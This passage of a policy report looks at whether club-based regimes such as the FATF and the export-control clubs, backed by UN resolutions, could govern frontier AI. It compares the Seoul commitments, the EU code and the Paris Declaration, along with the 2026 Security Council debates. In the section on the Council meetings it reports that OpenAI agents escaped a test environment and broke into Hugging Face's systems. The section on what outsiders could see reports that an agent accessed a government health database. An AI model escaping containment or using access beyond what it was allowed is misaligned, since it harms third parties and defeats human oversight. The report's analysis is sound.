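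France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" in 2025. According to the FATF, all six resolutions applied again from 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, and it updated its standards to match. FATF evaluators now grade countries on whether they apply the restored financial sanctions, although China, an FATF member, says those sanctions are no longer in force.

The resolutions returned "in the same manner" as before the deal. Read literally, that wording restores the 2010 references to the clubs' lists, which predate the 54 changes the Nuclear Suppliers Group finished in 2013. An exporter who checks only the current list could misjudge what the UN ban covers.

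Iran, Russia and China dispute the restoration of the sanctions. Russia calls the snapback illegal and argues that resolution 2231, which gave effect to the deal, expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished considering the issue, as Anadolu reported. The text of the resolution seems to favor the Western position, because it made the return of sanctions automatic and the 30-day period ended before the expiry date. The UN Secretary-General also proposed members for the restored panel of experts, which would make no sense if the sanctions had lapsed.

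But winning the legal argument has not led to monitoring. The Council never approved the proposed experts, and in September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate that eleven members supported, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

One option is for the Security Council to make a club's list binding on all states, while another club checks whether they obey it. The second club could follow the example of the like-minded governments that created their own monitoring team after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

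### The complaint from outside

Developing countries object that the clubs decide what they may buy without giving them a say. Article IV of the NPT recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and many governments see the supplier lists as an extra condition they never accepted. China brought this complaint to the General Assembly in 2021, although it has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004. China does not belong to the other three clubs, and the missile regime's members did not accept its application.

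China's resolution, 76/234, expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. It urges states to promote such trade without weakening their non-proliferation duties and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. The United States and most of its allies voted against it because they saw it as an attack on the clubs.

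In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow nuclear sales to India's inspected civilian plants, although India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. The group points to promises India made in return, including a continued halt to nuclear tests. Critics still have a good argument, because a non-nuclear country that had accepted inspections of all its nuclear facilities could reasonably wonder what it had gained by forgoing nuclear weapons. India has since applied to join the group, but admission requires consensus, and China and others have not agreed.

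In the IAEA's circular, the group says it understands outsiders' concerns but denies trying to deprive anyone of nuclear technology. It says its members have refused listed goods to few NPT countries, and that almost all refusals were to states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. It calls its guidelines a "public good" that helps any government carry out resolution 1540.

Much of this is fair. The lists are public and save a small country from writing its own, which addresses South Africa's complaint in 2004 that officials needed a list. But outsiders cannot check the claim about refusals because members keep their notices confidential. Outsiders also complain that they have no vote, and more seminars would not give them one.

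### Deadlock inside Wassenaar

A club can also become deadlocked. Russia and Ukraine both belong to Wassenaar, and since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to block additions to the control lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) reported that Russia has also obstructed new members, including Montenegro.

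Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still make minor changes to its control list. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists revised entries for lasers and cameras, and members removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. But they have struggled to agree on the newer technologies that most worry Western governments.

Several members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden wrote national lists, which can differ in wording and coverage. An item that needs a licence to leave Rotterdam might therefore leave another EU port without one. EU law partly remedies this by letting one member state require a licence for goods on another's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

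The EU then found a way to act together. On 23 May 2025 its member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" (European Commission, 2025). That phrase mattered because the Commission can add items to the EU list only to reflect commitments that governments have accepted in such clubs. The governments were treating a promise among some Wassenaar members as a Wassenaar commitment, even though Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed to it.

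The Commission added the first group of these items in September 2025. A second update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The update combines decisions by three of the clubs with commitments that EU governments made on their own, and covers some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026).

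Britain planned similar changes for early December, some arising from the clubs and others from "wider international commitments", according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). The United States also acts alone, as with the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on AI chips in overseas data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

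This works reasonably well where the willing countries make nearly all of a product, as they do with the most advanced chipmaking machines, but less well for goods that China or Russia can supply instead. It also leaves outsiders who want to follow the clubs' standards with several lists to choose from.

Other clubs have similar trouble. The Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary meeting in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree on a chair for 2026, so Argentina is staying on until the end of the year. The Australia Group, which has neither Russia nor China as a member, met as usual in 2025 and 2026. This suggests that a club's ability to agree depends more on who its members are than on how many it has.

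The FATF has about as many members as Wassenaar and suspended Russia in 2023. Wassenaar could hardly do the same under a strict consensus rule, since Russia would have to agree. The United States and its allies have considered excluding Russia or working without it, in what WorldECR (2024) called a "Wassenaar minus one". They have not replaced the arrangement, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle any existing instruments. Wassenaar's next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

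## Frontier AI commitments that could be put to the United Nations

When the Security Council banned nuclear exports to North Korea, the Nuclear Suppliers Group already had a detailed list for it to adopt. No such list exists for frontier AI, but since 2023 small groups of governments and companies have written or proposed about ten texts that a government could take to the UN. Most are promises by companies. UN resolutions impose duties on states, so a drafter would have to turn each promise into a law that every government must pass, just as resolution 1540 requires governments to pass laws controlling weapons dealers.

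### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each company promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework had to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

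Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and twelve of the twenty companies had done so by March 2025. The promise to stop is much harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own models have reached them.

On the summit's second day, 27 governments and the EU made a parallel promise to identify shared risk thresholds and develop compatible safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. China took part but did not sign. The signatories wanted proposals on thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but that summit's statement contained none, and Britain and the United States refused to sign it.

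The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a statement signed by 86 countries, including the United States and China. It has no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The thresholds disappeared as the number of signatories grew, which looks like dilution. But wider membership was probably not the only cause, because the hosts had also moved the summits' focus from safety towards investment and development.

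In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel prize winners and senior staff of the leading AI companies, called on governments to agree on firmer limits, or "red lines", for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025)). With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

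### The G7 code and the network of institutes

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023, lists eleven actions for organizations that develop the most advanced AI systems. These include testing a system before release, watching for misuse afterwards, publishing its capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents and protecting the model from theft. The code is voluntary, but more than 50 countries have joined a group that supports it.

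In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how developers apply the code. Twenty organizations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers but does not grade them. The answers are self-reported, so they have the same weakness as states' reports to the 1540 Committee, although outsiders can read every answer.

Governments have also set up their own institutes to test models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers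 how to evaluate a model but not how much risk is acceptable. A treaty or resolution would need both, but an agreed method is useful by itself because it makes results from different countries comparable, as the FATF's method does.

The institutes may not always have a model to test. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best known of them, cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

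### The EU code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of these texts. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission after consulting about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds any company that sells a covered model in Europe. Most large Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

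That chapter applies to the most capable models, which the law presumes to include any that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. A signatory must examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and normally bring in outside evaluators. It also has deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

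| Incident | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The AI Office can demand documents and test models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. No public authority has comparable powers to enforce any of the other texts here.

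The code already affects companies outside Europe. When OpenAI published a framework for managing risk, it cited both the code and a California transparency law, according to CIO Dive. A company that writes procedures for the European market may find it easier to use them everywhere. Market pressure would then spread the code's rules, as with the FATF's, but only to companies that want European customers.

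### Two statements from autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland published a short statement with leaders from eighteen other countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Britain, China, France and the United States were not on the original list. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

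The statement has three requests:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capabilities.

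It is the only one of these texts that directly asks UN members to consider a new institution. But it does not specify the capabilities, the tests or the institution's powers, so members would still have to negotiate the hardest issues.

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. So did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not include the American or Chinese governments, Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

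The declaration assigns duties by type of signatory, which makes it easier to turn into law than most summit statements. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use, when a model can already cause harm. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

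Several of these promises have wide exceptions. Developers need only support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that admits no outside evaluators today could argue that it need not start. Signatories must comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, but this adds little in countries whose authorities have done neither. No institution checks compliance. The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

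### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He had floated a global agreement in September, when he said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and he set out four guardrails. As described in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), they are:

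1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could become laws fairly easily. The other two are goals, and a government could not tell whether it had met them. The AI Security Institute is supposed to supply more detail by publishing proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Manchester summit is not until November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

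The institute's recent work suggests what the standards may look like. In October it described the technical practices it thought most urgent. It said these could later inform formal standards, but that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers (AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). If the new documents take the same approach, G20 members will be discussing good practice that is not yet a rule.

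The G20's big advantage over the group that met in Paris is that it includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home. This puts Britain in the awkward position of asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not require. Passing a short law first, even one that only gave the institute a right of access to models, would make the request more convincing.

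### Standards that the companies propose

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum to set AI standards. The forum would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The Kimberley Process offers a similar bargain, giving members access to a market.

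A fuller plan, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, came out on 21 September. It would have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead the work, with help from national institutes elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three subjects for the standards:

- how to measure progress towards AI that develops its own successors, and how much research inside a company already runs without people;
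- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that the last of these would cover incidents during testing as well as after release. These subjects are narrower than Britain's guardrails and more useful to a drafter. A government could require a company to report what share of its research is automated, but could hardly require AI to be a force for good.

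But OpenAI wants the standards to have no legal force of their own. They would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to write them into law. On the same day, the leaders who signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement asked for mandatory testing before deployment. Any negotiation would have to settle that disagreement early. The Paris Declaration, which OpenAI signed, is closer to the company's position.

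OpenAI is also working with Anthropic and Google on a private standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a self-regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 and had not announced a launch by the start of December.

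FINRA has authority because American law requires most brokers to join it and a federal agency oversees it and approves its rules. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, a developer that dislikes the standards could stay out. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Outsiders make much the same complaint about the FATF and the export-control clubs. The complaint would be even stronger against rules that three companies wrote and a UN body then made universal.

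Other parts of the companies' work may be easier to reuse. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found, plans to turn international standards into criteria that independent assessors can apply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, offers what the company calls a starting point for shared safety standards. It argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which goes further than the measuring and reporting OpenAI proposed in September.

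### What the UN has already adopted

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, the non-binding Resolution 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. That July, with US support, the Assembly adopted a non-binding Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure.

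In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. In it, governments agreed to create two AI bodies, and the Assembly settled the details in August 2025:

- The **Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It summarizes evidence each year in a report that must not prescribe policy.
- The **Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a regular meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It can exchange views but cannot adopt rules.

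Both deal only with non-military AI. They have wide support, but not from the most important government, the United States. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* notes that this was the first meeting for all UN members dedicated to AI governance. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. The organizers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. If a club takes its safety rules to the Assembly, many members will therefore probably ask for training,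 computing power and money in return.

### The Paris Declaration beside the Assembly's resolution

Comparing the Paris Declaration with resolution 78/265 shows how far the UN's existing language is from the duties that clubs now discuss.

| Subject | Paris Declaration (2026) | Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Frontier models, with no definition | All non-military AI systems |
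| Who acts | The signatory governments and companies, partly with separate duties | All UN members, with companies and others invited to help |
| Main verbs | "Commit", "recognize", "acknowledge" | "Encourages", "calls upon", "invites" |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Bias, false information, accidents, malicious use |
| Testing | A common framework, with published findings | Encouragement to test before deployment |
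| Outside evaluators | Developers support them where appropriate | No specific duty |
| Shutdown | Developers install mechanisms, including for internal use | Nothing |
| Incidents | Governments and companies share information on serious ones | Encouragement of channels for users and others to report them |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Nothing |
| Human rights | No mention | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
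| Poorer countries | Easier access to evaluation methods | Extensive passages on finance, technology and training |

The UN resolution omits the shutdown mechanisms, the whistleblower channels and any category for the most capable models, so it would give little help to an official who wanted to regulate a frontier developer. It adds human rights and development. The Paris signatories largely left these out of the declaration, which therefore offers little to a government with no AI industry.

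The Assembly's resolution came first, in early 2024, when fewer governments worried about losing control of AI, so the omissions are not evidence of dilution. The G7's Hiroshima code is a fairer comparison, because it is five months older than the resolution and the United States helped write both. The two overlap a good deal, on testing before release, finding flaws afterwards and labelling AI-generated content. But the G7 asked developers to do these things, while the Assembly only encouraged states to promote them.

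### Turning the promises into duties on states

The EU's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches could be a model for a UN commitment. A resolution could read: "All states shall require developers of frontier AI models in their territory to report the theft of a model to a national authority within five days." Because this wording specifies who must report, what they must report and by when, an outsider could check whether a country had passed the law. The drafters would still have to define a frontier model. They could use the EU's measure, the number of calculations used in training, but the threshold would need regular updating.

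The same method works for some of the other texts. States could require companies to publish the risk frameworks promised in Seoul, or to install the shutdown mechanisms promised in Paris. It does not work for a promise to agree on thresholds later, because the drafters would have no thresholds to copy.

The table rates each text as it stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Precision | State backing | Checkability | Readiness as a duty on states |
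|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments | Medium; companies set their own thresholds | Medium; two host governments promoted them | Medium; publication is visible, decisions to stop are not | Medium; states could require the frameworks |
| Seoul ministerial statement | Low | Medium; 27 governments and the EU, but no thresholds followed | Low | Low |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Medium | High; the G7 and more than 50 supporters | Low; ungraded self-reports | Medium; needs narrower duties |
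| Network's best practice | Medium; covers methods, not limits | Medium; ten members | Medium; depends on access to models | Low alone; useful as a technical annex |
| EU code of practice | High | High in the EU, untested elsewhere | High; an authority can demand documents and the Commission can fine | High, once drafters replace the EU institutions |
| Norwegian and Finnish statement | Low | Medium; no United States or China | Low | Low; a request to explore an institution |
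| Paris Declaration | Medium | Low; nine governments | Low; no monitoring body | Medium; some duties are already separate |
| Manchester Compact | Low until the standards appear | Low so far; only Britain has proposed it | Low so far | Low so far |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unknown; no published standards | None | Potentially high, through certified auditors | Low |
| OpenAI's September paper | Medium; three defined subjects | None | Medium; reports could follow common categories | Low; OpenAI wants governments to choose |

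## Whether the model fits frontier AI

Several people have proposed governing AI roughly as the FATF governs banks' checks on their customers. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman, a former chair of the FATF's risk group, argues that finance is a better guide than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities. Wagman would start with general norms on risks that governments already agree about. Panels of experts from governments and companies would then judge who meets those norms. Those who do would get market access, and the rest would face rising costs.

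Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already proposed a body that would certify countries instead of companies. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that the body would check whether a country's rules for civilian AI meet international standards, much as ICAO does for aviation. Certified countries could ban imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and ban sales of specialized chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues add that certification could require a country to apply both bans. The Kimberley Process has a similar rule for rough diamonds.

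Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* suggests expanding the G7's Hiroshima process as the G7 once expanded the FATF. A plan from SCSP, an American think tank, combines reviews by other members with weighted voting. States would have twice as many votes in total as companies and other non-state members, and each state's share would depend on how many leading AI developers it hosts. In an invented example with ten such developers, seven American, two Chinese and one French, the American government would hold 70 per cent of the states' votes. If the ten developers split the non-state votes equally, American companies would hold 70 per cent of those too. With so small a share of the votes, China would probably have little reason to join.

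The FATF is only one possible model. The review *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new AI bodies, based on seven kinds of institution.

Making a club's AI rules universal through a binding UN decision would work only if six premises are true:

1. A club can agree on a text.
2. Drafters can turn the text into duties that states are able to perform.
3. No permanent member of the Security Council vetoes it.
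4. A state that ignores it pays a cost.
5. Outsiders can observe whether states and companies comply.
6. The burdens and side effects are acceptable.

If the third premise fails, a club could still rely on market pressure, as the FATF did for years before the Council endorsed its standards. The fourth premise would then matter even more.

### Agreeing on a text that states can carry out

Governments signed two statements on frontier AI within seven weeks in autumn 2026, so small groups can evidently reach some agreement. But the American and Chinese governments signed neither. The FATF's founders included the countries with the biggest banks, and the Kimberley Process began with most of the main diamond producers and buyers. An AI group without the United States and China would have little frontier AI among its members to regulate.

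Such a club could still offer companies access to its customers. The EU's code already influences American companies because they want to sell in Europe, and a larger group of buyers would have more influence. This influence may be enough for rules about released products, but it gives buyers much less control over what a company does in its own laboratory.

Drafters can turn some existing promises into duties, such as reporting a stolen model by a deadline. Keeping those duties up to date is harder. When the Security Council applied the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list to Iran in 2006, it specified one edition and did not replace it until 2010. A four-year-old definition of frontier AI would be useless. Wagman would avoid this by judging results rather than specifying technical processes that will soon be obsolete. But a duty to achieve "safe" results could be as vague as resolution 1540's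 call for "appropriate" and "effective" controls.

The Council could instead order states to follow a standard that a technical body keeps updating. British law does something similar by requiring businesses to check the FATF's current list. Governments outside the technical body would then have to obey rules they had not seen when the Council voted, an arrangement Pakistan refused to accept in 2004. As a compromise, the technical body could update measurements, such as the computing threshold for a covered model, while only the Council could change states' duties.

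### The veto and the Council's 2026 meetings

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). France called the meeting and invited four outside speakers: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI platform Hugging Face.

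In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they took about 17,600 actions over five days. Bengio told the ambassadors that such behaviour would be criminal if a person did it, and that the companies had no convincing technical solution.

The speakers' requests overlapped a good deal, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

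- Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting and secure channels for warning others about new threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for ways to verify states' commitments and for common tests.
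- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do.

Amodei's ban is the closest to something the Council has ordered before. The governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concerns about AI were no reason to pause its development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026). A year earlier, he had told the Council that he rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025). President Trump had also rejected any international scheme the day before the 2026 meeting, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

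China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against "banding together into a petty us-vs-them clique" and criticized unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted AI to be a shared asset for humanity and called for technology companies to accept public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China therefore objects mainly to a small group making the rules, while the United States objects to making them global. A plan for a small group to write rules that the UN then makes universal has to overcome both objections.

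Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and said any talks should be between governments and based on consensus, according to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France asked governments to write rules together within the UN. The UK also supported a single set of global standards, but its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would pursue them through the G20.

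France also had to explain why the Council should deal with AI. It argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Liberia, an elected member, agreed that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council". But a joint statement on AI by four members in December 2025 avoided taking a position on governance, which the Stimson Center attributes to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

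The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate on new technology and conflict. Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted governments to cooperate on these through the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, which the General Assembly created. He did not propose that the Council legislate.

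Talks between the United States and China may be the best hope for a binding text. The two governments made a narrow deal on AI incidents in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November.

If the United States and China wrote down a shared rule, the Security Council could act quickly, as it did on resolution 1540 once the permanent members had agreed. Wagman thinks an understanding between them is essential but would need a wider group, such as the G20, to put pressure on everyone else.

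A disaster could also change minds, as the September 2001 attacks did. The July break-in was serious, but it did not persuade the United States to support international controls. At present a general resolution on frontier AI would probably fail. A narrow one on biological weapons has a better chance, because it would mainly restrain non-state actors and would not need a new institution. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a new Council body for AI, but that existing bodies could take on more of the work.

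### Access to banks and access to chips

The FATF's standards spread because countries feared losing their links to foreign banks. An AI club could threaten to cut off access to advanced chips and cloud computing (renting computers in somebody else's data centre), but the two threats differ in important ways.

| | Foreign banks | Advanced chips and cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls access | Large banks in many countries, which need access to dollars | A few companies, mostly American, Taiwanese and Dutch; American export rules reach most of them |
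| Who can do without it | Almost nobody | Countries that only use AI can often manage with older chips; China makes its own, though they are less capable |
| How soon exclusion hurts | Days or weeks | Days for cloud computing; perhaps years for a country that already has chips |
| What the sellers want | To drop risky customers who earn them little | To keep customers who may earn them billions |

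Control over chips is more concentrated than control over banking. American companies design most advanced AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and a Dutch company is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for making them. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could exclude a new developer from the frontier more easily than the FATF can isolate a country's banks.

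But chip companies have the opposite incentive to banks, which often drop more customers than the FATF wants. A chip company loses a great deal of money when it turns away a data centre, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the rule or look for a way round it. Governments would therefore have to enforce exclusion themselves.

The threat of withholding chips is also weakest against the countries that matter most. The United States controls most of the chip supply, so nobody can use the threat against American developers. The FATF has a similar problem with the United States. China has faced American chip controls for years and has responded by building its own industry. The threat would work better on a country that wants to host large data centres but cannot make chips, such as one of the Gulf states.

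Open-weight models weaken the threat further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy. The best ones are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest closed models, so a country that loses access to American models can still use good ones. Chip controls would still limit such a country, because it would need many chips to serve millions of people or train a rival to the leading models. They would do much less to stop a small group that needs only one copy of a dangerous model.

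Finally, the United States has the most control over chips but does not want to use it this way. It leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that at the partnership's June 2026 summit, an American official, Jacob Helberg, told governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The United States does restrict chip exports, but mainly to protect its lead and keep the technology from rivals' armed forces.

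Buyers could also apply pressure by refusing AI products that fail a safety test. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Unlike chip controls, this could work on American companies, but the United States might retaliate. It has already pressured other governments into exempting its companies from the 15 per cent minimum tax. A large group of buyers acting together would be harder to pressure than any one of them.

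### What an outsider could see

A foreign official can easily check whether a country has passed an AI law, but the FATF's evaluations show that passing a law is weak evidence of results. For models already on sale, testers could pose as ordinary customers, as *Global Shell Games* did. They could ask a model thousands of questions about dangerous biology and count how often it helped, without the company's permission. This would be cheaper than visiting a port or a bank, and the results would be easier to compare.

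This method doesn't work for models that a company uses only internally, and loss of control may begin with those models. Outsiders learned about the July break-in partly because the agents had attacked a company that kept records and published them. On the day of the September Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics. According to a headline in The News International, the government was informed only months later. A victim can report an attack only if it notices it, and an unsafe agent that never leaves the company's computers has no outside victim to report it.

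Delangue's proposal to share records of agents' actions would help, as would inspectors in the laboratories. Companies would object that both could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. Confidential inspections might satisfy them, since bank supervisors already see a lot of information that competitors do not. Inspectors from a foreign rival would be much harder to accept, so it is more realistic for each government to inspect its own developers and for other governments to review the inspectors' work. The FATF uses this approach, which depends on governments being willing to inspect.

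### Burdens and side effects

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a rule limited to the most capable models would require little of them. They might need only a short law and an office that can receive reports, which is much less than resolution 1540 requires of a small island with a container port. Countries that already have technical staff would have the heaviest work.

The burden grows if the rule also covers everyone who runs or sells access to a model. Companies could respond as banks did, and harsher penalties would make that more likely. A cloud provider that has to check every customer may decide that a university in a poor country isn't worth the trouble, and a developer that fears a large fine may block all questions about viruses, including those from doctors.

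Governments could also abuse the rule, as some did with resolution 1373, which left "terrorist acts" undefined. If a resolution on AI required states to prevent "harmful use" without defining it, a government could require a license for every chatbot and refuse one to any that criticizes the government.

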